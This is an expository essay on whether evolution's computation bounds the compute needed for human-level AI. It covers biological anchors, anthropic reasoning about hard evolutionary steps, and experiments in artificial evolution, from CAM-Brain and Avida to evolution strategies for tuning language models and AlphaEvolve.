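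Zador prefers to see training as a mixture of evolution and learning. Animals learn in two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and each animal's own learning as the inner one. A network that starts with random weights inherits nothing, so its training has to supply both what evolution would have built in and what an animal would learn for itself. He therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training in which every example comes with the right answer. Language models offer some support for this view, because a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its parameters. This looks more like an animal's learning than the original training does.

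We can't tell from the size of the genome how much computation the outer loop needs, because a short answer may still be hard to find. A 40-digit code fits in 17 bytes, but guessing it could take 10^40 attempts. The lifetime sum therefore estimates the computation needed for one training run after somebody has found a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, not the computation needed to find one. Byrnes can accept this and still argue that engineers don't need to replay evolution, because they find algorithms by thinking and running small experiments. People who hold the search premise dispute that engineers can do this for human-level intelligence.

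### Two anchors between the extremes

Cotra included the lifetime sum among her biological anchors but raised her middle estimate from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, for three reasons. Networks learned much less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, for example, needed the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience to learn StarCraft II. Paul Christiano had also found, in a rough comparison, that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. And babies may start with a basic grasp of objects, faces and language that a network has to learn.

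She then all but ruled out amounts that companies could already afford, reasoning that someone would have built transformative AI by now if those amounts were enough. This raised the middle estimate to about 10^28. According to Epoch AI's summary of her method, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

She gave her genome anchor a weight of 10 per cent. It assumes that evolution searched among small genomes rather than all possible large brains, and that engineers could do something similar. The model would have 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome, but would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Judging a change to a genome may take years of an animal's life, so each training example would average about five years of simulated experience. The middle estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, enough for around two billion such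 examples.

Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a model. It would do more than ten million operations per parameter each second, while ordinary networks do between 1 and 100 each time they process an input. She also applied the anchor to mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the anchor were right, training a model with as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes to pick up new video games quickly would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020. Various attempts had failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. Those failures are weaker evidence that no compact design exists, because researchers may not know how to search for one.

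### How many words a child needs

People need far less language to learn from than today's networks do, which is the clearest sign that the two learn differently. English conversation runs at about 2.5 words a second. A child who heard non-stop talk for 16 hours a day would hear about 53 million words a year, or 210 million by the age of four and a billion by the age of 20. Real children hear far fewer, because people talk around them for only part of the day.

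GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. That is over 200 times the 20-year-old's maximum. Kimi K2 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, which is at least 7,000 times that maximum and 35,000 times the four-year-old's.

Not all of this gap comes from structure built into the child's brain. Language models learn many languages, programming and an enormous number of facts, so they train on much more data than they would need to speak like a four-year-old. Children also see and touch the things people talk about. If Moravec was right that the retina detects about ten million edges and movements a second, one eye sends the brain around 8 × 10^14 such signals during a child's waking hours in the first four years, far more than the number of tokens Kimi K2 was trained on. But children who are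 born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be essential. Children can also ask questions and see how people respond, which a model learning to predict text can't do.

Comparing children with chimpanzees rules out some of these explanations. Chimpanzees raised among people hear the same speech and see the same objects, and some learn to use signs or symbols, but none has learned language as a child does. The genetic part of that difference has to fit in the few megabytes of DNA that changed after the two lineages split. It could be a stronger drive to attend to speech, a better learning rule or a larger cortex, but it can't be anything like a full description of how people talk.

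## Whether the evolution of intelligence was a lucky accident

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for the evolutionary search on Earth, where it succeeded. If the same search fails on almost every other planet with life, a computer that repeated it once would probably fail too. The no-luck premise rules out this possibility by assuming that Earth was typical. Earth's success can't show that it was typical, because intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where the search succeeded even if such planets were very rare (the observation selection effect).

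Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, explains why the existence of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Every planet with someone to ask the question has intelligence, however hard it was to evolve. By contrast, if the sonar bats use were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't that hard.

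The selection effect could hide an enormous amount of luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe an easy universe, where intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and a hard one, where it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000. The observable universe has perhaps 10^24 stars, so the hard universe must be far larger than the part we can see. If we live in the hard universe, the luck could have come at any stage our ancestors had to pass through, including the origin of life or of nerve cells.

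### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what observers should infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of these people, who knows the setup, learns that her room is among the first ten and must decide how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

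Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample of some group, called the reference class. Suppose the group is everyone God created. Before the woman sees her number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. Her low number is therefore 100 times as likely if the coin landed heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

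Under the Self-Indication Assumption, observers should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before the woman looks at her number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people she could be. Her low number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as before, so the two effects cancel and she ends up at even odds.

The two rules also give different answers about evolution. Under the first, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every member of the class comes from a planet where it evolved. Under the second, our existence is almost enough by itself to show that we live in the easy universe. For the same number of planets with life, the easy universe has about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as the hard one, so someone who started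 with even odds should now favour it by 10^1000 to 1. Even if evidence from fossils and genetics favoured the hard universe by 10^24 to 1, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 for the easy one.

The second rule doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we live on an old planet and see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, and an earlier one might have settled Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not as rare as 1 in 10^1000.

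Some people reject the second rule because it reaches this conclusion almost regardless of the evidence. The rule also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the rule would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has an absurd number of copies "on other planes", because the extra observers would outweigh any implausibility.

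The first rule has a different problem, because its answer depends on the reference class. If the woman compares herself only with people who have discovered they are in the first ten rooms, she learns nothing from her low number, and the odds stay even.

Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption needs little more to accept the no-luck premise. Everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

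### Intelligence outside the human line

Observers are guaranteed to find intelligence in their own species, but not in octopuses, crows or elephants. If similar abilities evolved separately in several lineages (convergent evolution), those abilities can't be extremely hard to evolve from whatever the lineages had in common.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses use tools and communicate visually. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

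But the luck could have come before these lineages separated. Their common ancestor already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once (some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs separately). If most possible kinds of neuron could never lead to intelligence, and Earth happened to get one that could, then every clever animal has benefited from the same luck. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

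Evolution could also have needed luck later, to get from the abilities of a crow to those of a person. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give language as a possible example. People can combine two words into a unit, combine that unit with another, and continue without limit. If this ability required 30 genetic changes that were useless until all were present, natural selection could not have favoured them one at a time. If each change had an even chance of being present, the full set would appear about once in a billion tries. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, with each change useful in itself, in which case it did not need this kind of luck.

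The first species to reach human-level intelligence may stop others from reaching it, so the fact that no other living species has done so is weaker evidence of luck than it seems. Mills, Macalady and colleagues note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. They also write that tool use, problem-solving and most other components of human intelligence exist to some degree in other animals.

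Animal intelligence also may not scale up to a human level. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods do not extend easily to other tasks. A crow's brain may likewise work in a way that evolution could never have developed into human-level intelligence. If so, the fact that crows evolved intelligence is little evidence that human intelligence was easy to evolve.

Convergent evolution is therefore good evidence that evolution didn't need extreme luck to get from the first nervous systems to animals like crows. It leaves open whether extreme luck was needed to produce the first neurons or to take the last step to human intelligence.

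### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Another clue is how late we evolved. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that such late timing suggests intelligence is rare.

He considered three possibilities:

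- Intelligence usually takes much less time than a planet stays habitable. We should then have evolved much earlier.
- It usually takes about as long as a planet stays habitable. This would be a coincidence, because the lifetime of a star and the pace of evolution depend on unrelated processes.
- It usually takes far longer. Almost every planet then becomes uninhabitable first, but the rare successes tend to come late, as ours did.

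Carter preferred the last explanation. He proposed that intelligence requires one or more "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable.

The economist Robin Hanson used locks to illustrate how long the steps to intelligence would take on planets where it evolved. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open, so nearly everyone fails. In Hanson's example of a success, the times are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still open faster, but the other three take about equally long, even though their average times range from 1 to 100 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

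This happens because a very hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment in the time available. If we look only at successes with n hard steps, their dates are like n points dropped at random on a line. On average, such points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step number m:

m × habitable period ÷ (n + 1)

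With four hard steps and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, the steps occur on average 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years after the period starts. That leaves 1.1 billion years after the last step, close to the habitable time Earth seems to have remaining.

The time left also limits the number of hard steps. The chance that n random points all fall in the first 80 per cent of a line is 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21 per cent, the figure Hanson reported. For twenty it is about 1 per cent, and for a hundred about 2 in 10 billion. Carter first proposed one or two steps, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for most of the Sun's 10-billion-year life. After other scientists lowered that estimate, he raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

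Intelligence probably didn't depend on hundreds of very unlikely steps. But the timing of its evolution puts no limit on how unlikely each of the few steps it did depend on was.

It does make it unlikely that several hard steps were recent. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last was the emergence of humans, the chance that another fell within those six million years is about half a per cent. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil goes further and argues that the change from apes to humans happened too quickly to be a hard step.

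That is true only if the wait for this step began when apes appeared. Watson counts the emergence of humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. On his view, the wait lasted hundreds of millions of years and happened to end with apes, so the timing allows for one very lucky step near the end.

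Some kinds of luck would not affect how long evolution took. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a million can lead to intelligence, and whichever design comes first crowds out the rest. Intelligence would be rare, but on the planets that got the right design, that design would have evolved quickly.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, speculate that other genetic codes may have been easier to evolve than ours but less able to support complex life. On a planet with complex life, the better code must have appeared before a worse one took over, so it would appear early however unlikely it was. The early origin of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence that life starts easily.

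### What the fossil record can rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how long each major step would take on an average planet. They used the dates of the first oceans (4.2 billion years ago), life (3.8), eukaryotes (1.8), sexual reproduction (1.2) and human intelligence (about now). Eukaryotes are organisms, such as animals and plants, whose cells have a nucleus. The total habitable period was 5.2 billion years.

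They had no good prior estimate of any step's average time, so they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, with a correction for the selection effect. The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence in time:

| Steps in the model | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
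|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

These results depend heavily on the range of times assumed at the start for a single step, which extends to 10^19 years, almost a billion times the age of the universe. The dates rule out very fast steps, because those would have happened sooner. But the dates can't be used to distinguish a step that takes a trillion years from one that takes 10^19, since both would look the same on a planet where they succeeded. Most of the probability therefore goes to the slow rates, and the researchers chose how slow those could be.

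Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how much this choice matters. If each step in a three-step model takes at most about 40 billion years on average, there is a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has better than a one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider such a low maximum unrealistic, but nobody understands the origin of eukaryotes or of language well enough to say what the maximum should be. The study shows that the fossil record is compatible with extreme luck, which is a weaker finding than its title suggests.

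The evidence that a step toward intelligence wasn't a lucky accident would be much stronger if the step had happened independently more than once. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be extremely unlikely once its prerequisites exist. If scientists found a form of life unrelated to all others, the same would apply to the origin of life.

The hard-steps model also predicts that something makes planets around red dwarfs far less suitable for complex life than planets around stars like the Sun. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. If red dwarfs' planets were equally suitable, then with two steps they would be 200^2, or 40,000, times as likely to produce intelligence, and with four steps more than a billion times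 as likely. We would then expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf, but we orbit a shorter-lived star. If astronomers find that red dwarfs' planets are just as suitable, that would be strong evidence against the model.

### A slow planet instead of a rare event

Mills and colleagues suggest another explanation for our late arrival: Earth couldn't have supported people until late in its history. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. Earth's air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived here for only the last 9 per cent of the planet's existence. Eukaryotes and animals need less oxygen, but the air had almost none for about the first half of that time. If each step came reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, we could have evolved late without being lucky.

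They also have to explain why steps such as the origin of eukaryotes seem to have happened only once. One possibility is that other lineages took the same step but died out. For example, the structures that plants use to capture sunlight seemed to have originated only once, more than a billion years ago. Then biologists recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, around 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three such species. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably know nothing about them.

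The first success may also prevent later ones. For instance, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, the surface no longer had the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are fairly evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version in which the last steps couldn't begin until oxygen levels rose, and still found a probability of over 60 per cent that intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving, though this again reflects the very slow rates they allowed.

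Watson combines the two explanations. He estimates that about 1.5 billion years of Earth's history went to slow changes that had to follow earlier steps, such as the build-up of oxygen after photosynthesis evolved. Adding these delays to the model reduces the best fit from four hard steps to two or three. His candidates for these steps are the origins of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans.

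Telescope observations may eventually help decide between these views. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should almost never find oxygen-rich atmospheres created by life. If Mills and colleagues are right, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

But many of these steps, however lucky, don't matter to someone building a machine, because a computer program doesn't need photosynthesis or a cell nucleus. Shulman makes the same point about multicellular life. Luck could make intelligence hard to engineer only if evolution needed it to produce the basic design of nervous systems or to get from clever animals to people.

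### How much luck could add to the search

The simplest way to allow for luck is to multiply evolution's computation by the number of planets it takes for intelligence to evolve once. If that number is 10^20, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^61. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard universe, where the number is 10^1000, the estimate becomes 10^1041.

This probably overstates the computation needed. Ahuja and Schmidt credit John Schulman, an AI researcher, with the objection that many separate searches are much less useful than one long search with the same total computation. If evolution completes three of four steps on one planet, that progress doesn't help on another planet, but a longer search on the same planet can build on it. With n hard steps, doubling the time makes success about 2^n times as likely, as long as success is still rare.

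Erdil used this relationship in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* to estimate a correction. Hanson had argued that civilisations that expand through space originate about a billion light years apart, which would help explain why we see none. A cube that size contains around 10^20 planets, so Erdil took the chance of success on each planet to be about 10^-20. For n equally hard steps, the search must then run about 10^(20/n) times longer:

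| Hard steps | How many times longer the search must run | Cotra's total becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 FLOP |

Erdil assumed about ten steps and considered a factor of 100 relatively insignificant. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise his position as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the total to as much as 10^47 FLOP. This is close to the result for three steps, the low end of the range Hanson considered plausible. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the figure depends heavily on Hanson's model.

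For a given number of steps, the table also shows the smallest possible correction, because it assumes that all the steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that one of two steps has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in time and the other a 1 in 10^18 chance. The overall chance is still 10^-20, but the search must run about 10^18 times longer, rather than 10^10, to allow for the harder step. Erdil also acknowledged that, in an infinite universe, the number of planets needed for one success could be arbitrarily large. Six orders of magnitude is therefore not a firm upper limit.

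Erdil argued that no correction is needed if every ability that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, because none of them would then have been a hard step. But if Watson is right that the emergence of humans was a hard step, a machine-based search might need the same luck.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that evolution might have been unlucky instead, in which case a second search would need less computation than the first. The reply was that the apparent absence of aliens points to good luck at some stage, but that luck could have come as early as the origin of life, a step a programmer can skip.

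Artificial networks provide evidence that avoids most of these problems. Every civilisation must find that it evolved, but it need not find that its engineers can train a network to write programs and prove theorems after a few decades of work. That success would be very surprising if workable designs for intelligence were as rare as in the 1 in 10^1000 case. These networks learned from text that people wrote, so they don't show that evolution would succeed again from scratch. But they make it less likely that the abilities they learned require a brain design that evolution could have found only by extraordinary luck.

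## What artificial evolution has produced so far

Nobody has repeated natural selection's search, but people have run far smaller versions on computers since the 1960s. The results show what such a search can find, and how quickly the computation it needs grows as the thing being evolved gets larger.

Suppose again that a neuron has the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 0.5 and −0.2, so it passes on 0.4 when it should pass on 1. An evolutionary algorithm might start with four randomly changed copies:

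| Copy | Weights | Output | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 and −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The algorithm keeps A and C. It can combine them, a step called crossover, by taking the first weight from A and the second from C. That gives an output of 1.2, which is no better than C. The algorithm can also change C again, and a lucky change to weights of 0.4 and 0.1 gives 1.1. After two rounds and six candidates, the error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 without the algorithm calculating why C was better than B.

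### A billion neurons by 2001

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories in Japan, set out to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, in a project called CAM-Brain. His paper *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* argued that such a brain would be too complex for people to design. Evolution needs only a score that keeps rising, so it could build a system that nobody understands.

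The neurons were made from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states according to their neighbours' states. Each module was a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells with room for about 1,000 neurons. A string of roughly 90,000 bits determined where the axons and dendrites grew, turned and branched. Once they had grown, the program sent signals into the module and scored the output.

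*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes evolving a module to compute exclusive-or. They tested each circuit on the four possible pairs of inputs for 64 time steps each, so a perfect score was 256. With 15 circuits per generation, the best circuit scored 240 after about 20 generations, or about 300 trials. It lost nearly all of the other 16 points because signals took time to cross the cube. De Garis and colleagues suggested the search was quick because very many of the possible circuits would work.

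Evolving a harder module could take 60,000 trials. If each trial updated all 13,824 cells 1,000 times, the run needed 829 billion updates, which took 69 minutes on the best machine then available. The CAM-Brain Machine, built for the project, could do 150 billion updates a second and finish the run in under six seconds. Shorter runs took about one second.

The CAM-Brain Machine could hold about 32,000 modules with up to 40 million neurons in total. *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis and Korkin, 2000) raised the maximum to 75 million, still less than a tenth of the promised billion. The machine's first brain was meant to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

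Evolution produced only part of the design. People had to decide what each module should do, write a test for it and choose how to connect the modules. The machine could evolve 32,000 modules in nine hours, at one second each. If a person needed an hour to specify each module, specifying them all would take 16 years of full-time work. De Garis and colleagues predicted that human creativity would become the bottleneck.

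The project ended before anyone had assembled a brain. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002), a mailing-list post, reproduces de Garis's own account. Starlab, a Brussels laboratory, hired de Garis and bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars, but did not pay the full price. The colleague who had designed the hardware switched the machine off over the internet, and Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. The failure was therefore mostly financial, and we can learn little from it about whether 32,000 evolved modules would have worked together.

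### Digital organisms

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world of short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Programs that copied themselves faster became more common, so Ray did not need to specify a task or a separate fitness function.

Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved. They could not copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Some hosts then became resistant, and others evolved to exploit the parasites. One later program could copy itself with 22 instructions. Ray designed none of these adaptations, but nearly all of them were ways of copying more efficiently.

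Avida, a related system from the 1990s, also rewards programs for doing calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They started with programs that could only copy themselves, and gave extra processor time to any that performed one of nine logic functions. The hardest function compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. The shortest known program for it had 19 instructions. Each position can hold any of 26 instructions, so there are 26^19, or about 8 × 10^26, programs of that length.

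The hardest function evolved in 23 of 50 populations, which had each tested an average of about 12 million different programs. When the researchers repeated the experiment without rewarding the eight simpler functions, none of the 50 new populations evolved it, although they tested more programs. This fits Moravec's argument that evolution succeeds by building in stages.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent through 111 mutations and found that 18 of them had made the program less fit when they first appeared. So at least some complex abilities can evolve without the completely smooth path of improvements that Shulman and Bostrom described. But the researchers had chosen which simpler functions to reward, and the search failed without those rewards.

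Artificial worlds like these eventually stop producing much that is new. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues measured how new adaptations accumulated in several artificial worlds and in the fossil record, and found continuing growth only in the fossils.

One explanation is that these simulated worlds offer too few ways to survive and reproduce. A program in Tierra can compete only for memory and processor time, and a program in Avida that can already perform all nine functions can gain only by running them more efficiently. On Earth, new organisms create opportunities for others. Plants can feed grazing animals, which can feed predators, and all of them can carry parasites.

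Another possible explanation is that the experiments were too small. Lenski's populations had 3,600 programs each, while Cotra's estimate of evolution's search assumes 10^21 animals alive at any time. Nobody knows which explanation matters more. If the problem is that the environments offer too few ways to survive and reproduce, running Tierra for 10^41 FLOP would produce little more than programs that copy themselves very efficiently.

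### Evolving networks and learning algorithms

Other researchers gave up on open-ended worlds and used evolution to solve particular problems. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with very simple networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. In the best-known test, a network had to balance two poles on a moving cart without receiving the speeds of the cart or poles as input. NEAT solved this after testing an average of about 33,000 networks, a fifth as many as the best earlier method needed.

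In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that changes only the weights, to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. The training took 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari video games, the method needed three to ten times as much experience as a comparable gradient-based method. But the work was easy to divide among many processors, because each one only had to send a score.

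Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET in 2019 to keep evolution from running out of challenges. It evolves two-dimensional obstacle courses alongside the networks that control a two-legged walker, and adds a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. Walkers can also move between courses. A run took about 10 days on 256 cores. Some courses were so hard that the researchers could not train a walker on them from scratch, and walkers had to train on other courses first. All the courses were still made of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, because the researchers had provided no other obstacles.

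AutoML-Zero, from Esteban Real and colleagues at Google in 2020, evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The algorithms had to learn to sort small pictures into two categories. Evolution produced a two-layer network that adjusted its weights by gradient descent, a method nobody had programmed in. Even for simple tasks, a good algorithm could be as rare as one in 10^12 candidates. Testing that many random candidates at 10,000 a second would take a single processor core about three years.

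Evolution can therefore discover a general learning method as well as solutions to single tasks. But the researchers had divided each algorithm into parts for setting up memory, predicting and learning, so the search did not have to discover that learning was useful.

### The cost of working without gradients

Researchers train most large networks with gradient descent, the method AutoML-Zero rediscovered, because it finds improvements more efficiently than random changes do. For a network with d parameters, gradient descent can calculate the best direction in which to change them all with about three times the computation of running the network once. On average, the part of a random change that lies in that direction is about 1/√d of its total length. That is a hundredth for 10,000 parameters and less than one part in 80,000 for 7 billion.

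Evolution strategies reduce this problem by using all the candidates instead of keeping only the best. They add the random changes together, weighting each by how far its score was above or below average, so changes that scored below average are subtracted. The useful parts of the changes add up, while the useless parts point in different directions and partly cancel.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much useless movement remains. If N is the number of candidates, then for every unit of movement in the best direction, each step contains this much in other directions:

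√((d − 1) ÷ N)

Halving the useless movement takes four times as many candidates. Reducing it to the size of the useful movement takes about as many candidates as the network has parameters, so a network with 10,000 parameters needs about 10,000 candidates per step, and one with 7 billion needs about 7 billion. Scoring each candidate means running the network at least once, so the larger network would need more than 2 billion times as much computation per step as gradient descent.

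The total computation for the step grows with the square of the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters doubles both the number of candidates needed and the computation needed to run each one, so the step takes four times as much computation. With gradient descent, it takes only twice as much.

Gradients are not always available. If a program can only pass or fail a test, the result doesn't show which small change would help. Natural selection was similarly limited to whether animals survived and reproduced. Where engineers do have gradients, they can avoid the trial and error that evolution required.

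### Tuning billions of parameters with thirty candidates

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) improved a large language model by evolution with only 30 candidates per step, which should be impossible by the reasoning above. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

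Tuning with evolution raised the share of puzzles solved by a model with 7 billion parameters from 31 per cent to 67 per cent. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, which uses gradients to make well-rewarded answers more likely, reached 55 per cent at best. A model with half a billion parameters went from 0.1 per cent to 14 per cent with evolution, but only to 0.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues say that earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more candidates for networks with at most a few million parameters.

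With 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates, the formula gives about 15,000 units of useless movement for every useful one. The model still improves because each step includes a little movement in the right direction and most of the rest does no harm. A trained language model has so many parameters that moving them together in a random direction can leave its answers nearly unchanged.

Liang, Song and colleagues argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that tuning a trained model depends on only a few directions, and that their number does not grow in proportion to the model's size. To test this, they made random changes to models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how much the best of N changes helped. The benefit levelled off once N reached around 30 to 40 for every size of model.

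Earlier evidence had suggested the same thing. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta taught a model with hundreds of millions of parameters to recognise whether two sentences meant the same thing. They adjusted only 200 numbers, each of which changed all the parameters at once in a random pattern, and got 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

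Dailey and colleagues found that late in training, all 30 changed copies often did worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Finding good candidates therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. The random changes were large enough to damage every copy, but copies that had moved in better directions were damaged less. The weighted average of the changes was only about a tenth as long as a single change, so the model could move in a good direction without going far enough to do the same damage.

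The model improved more slowly when the researchers followed only the best of the 30 copies and took a step of the same small size. The method is therefore quite unlike ordinary selection, which cannot make progress if every offspring is worse than its parent.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that 30 candidates are enough. It calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for language models, because random changes have almost nothing in common with useful ones. It proposes searching a much smaller space, built from directions already known to reduce error. Both sides agree that only a few directions matter, but disagree about whether random changes to all the parameters are a good way to find them.

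All of these experiments started with models that gradient descent had already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) show how much difference this makes. They made 5,000 randomly changed copies of each trained language model, kept the best 50 and let them vote on the answers. This did about as well as standard tuning methods, although part of the gain came from giving answers in the right format. Good versions are so rare around an untrained network that random changes have almost no chance of finding one.

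Evolution can also train a language model from scratch, but it needs many more candidates. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict text one character at a time, using up to 1,048,576 candidates per step. The largest run took about 180 times as much processor time as training a similar-sized network with gradient descent. The evolved model predicted slightly better, but the two networks had different designs, so the comparison is not exact.

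The same team used evolution to tune a trained model with 14 billion parameters in 12 hours on 32 processors. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Evolution can therefore be a practical way to improve a large network that already works, but these results are no reason to expect that it could train one from random weights with a reasonable amount of computation.

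### Letting a language model propose the changes

In the methods above, the changes are random. A newer group of systems evolves computer programs and uses a language model to generate each change. The system gives the model earlier programs and their scores, and the model writes a new version meant to score higher.

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the system runs each new program, and a database keeps the most promising ones for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Among methods that also extend to larger matrices, the previous best for complex numbers was 49, achieved by applying a 1969 method twice.

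AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. When its developers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and beat it in about a fifth.

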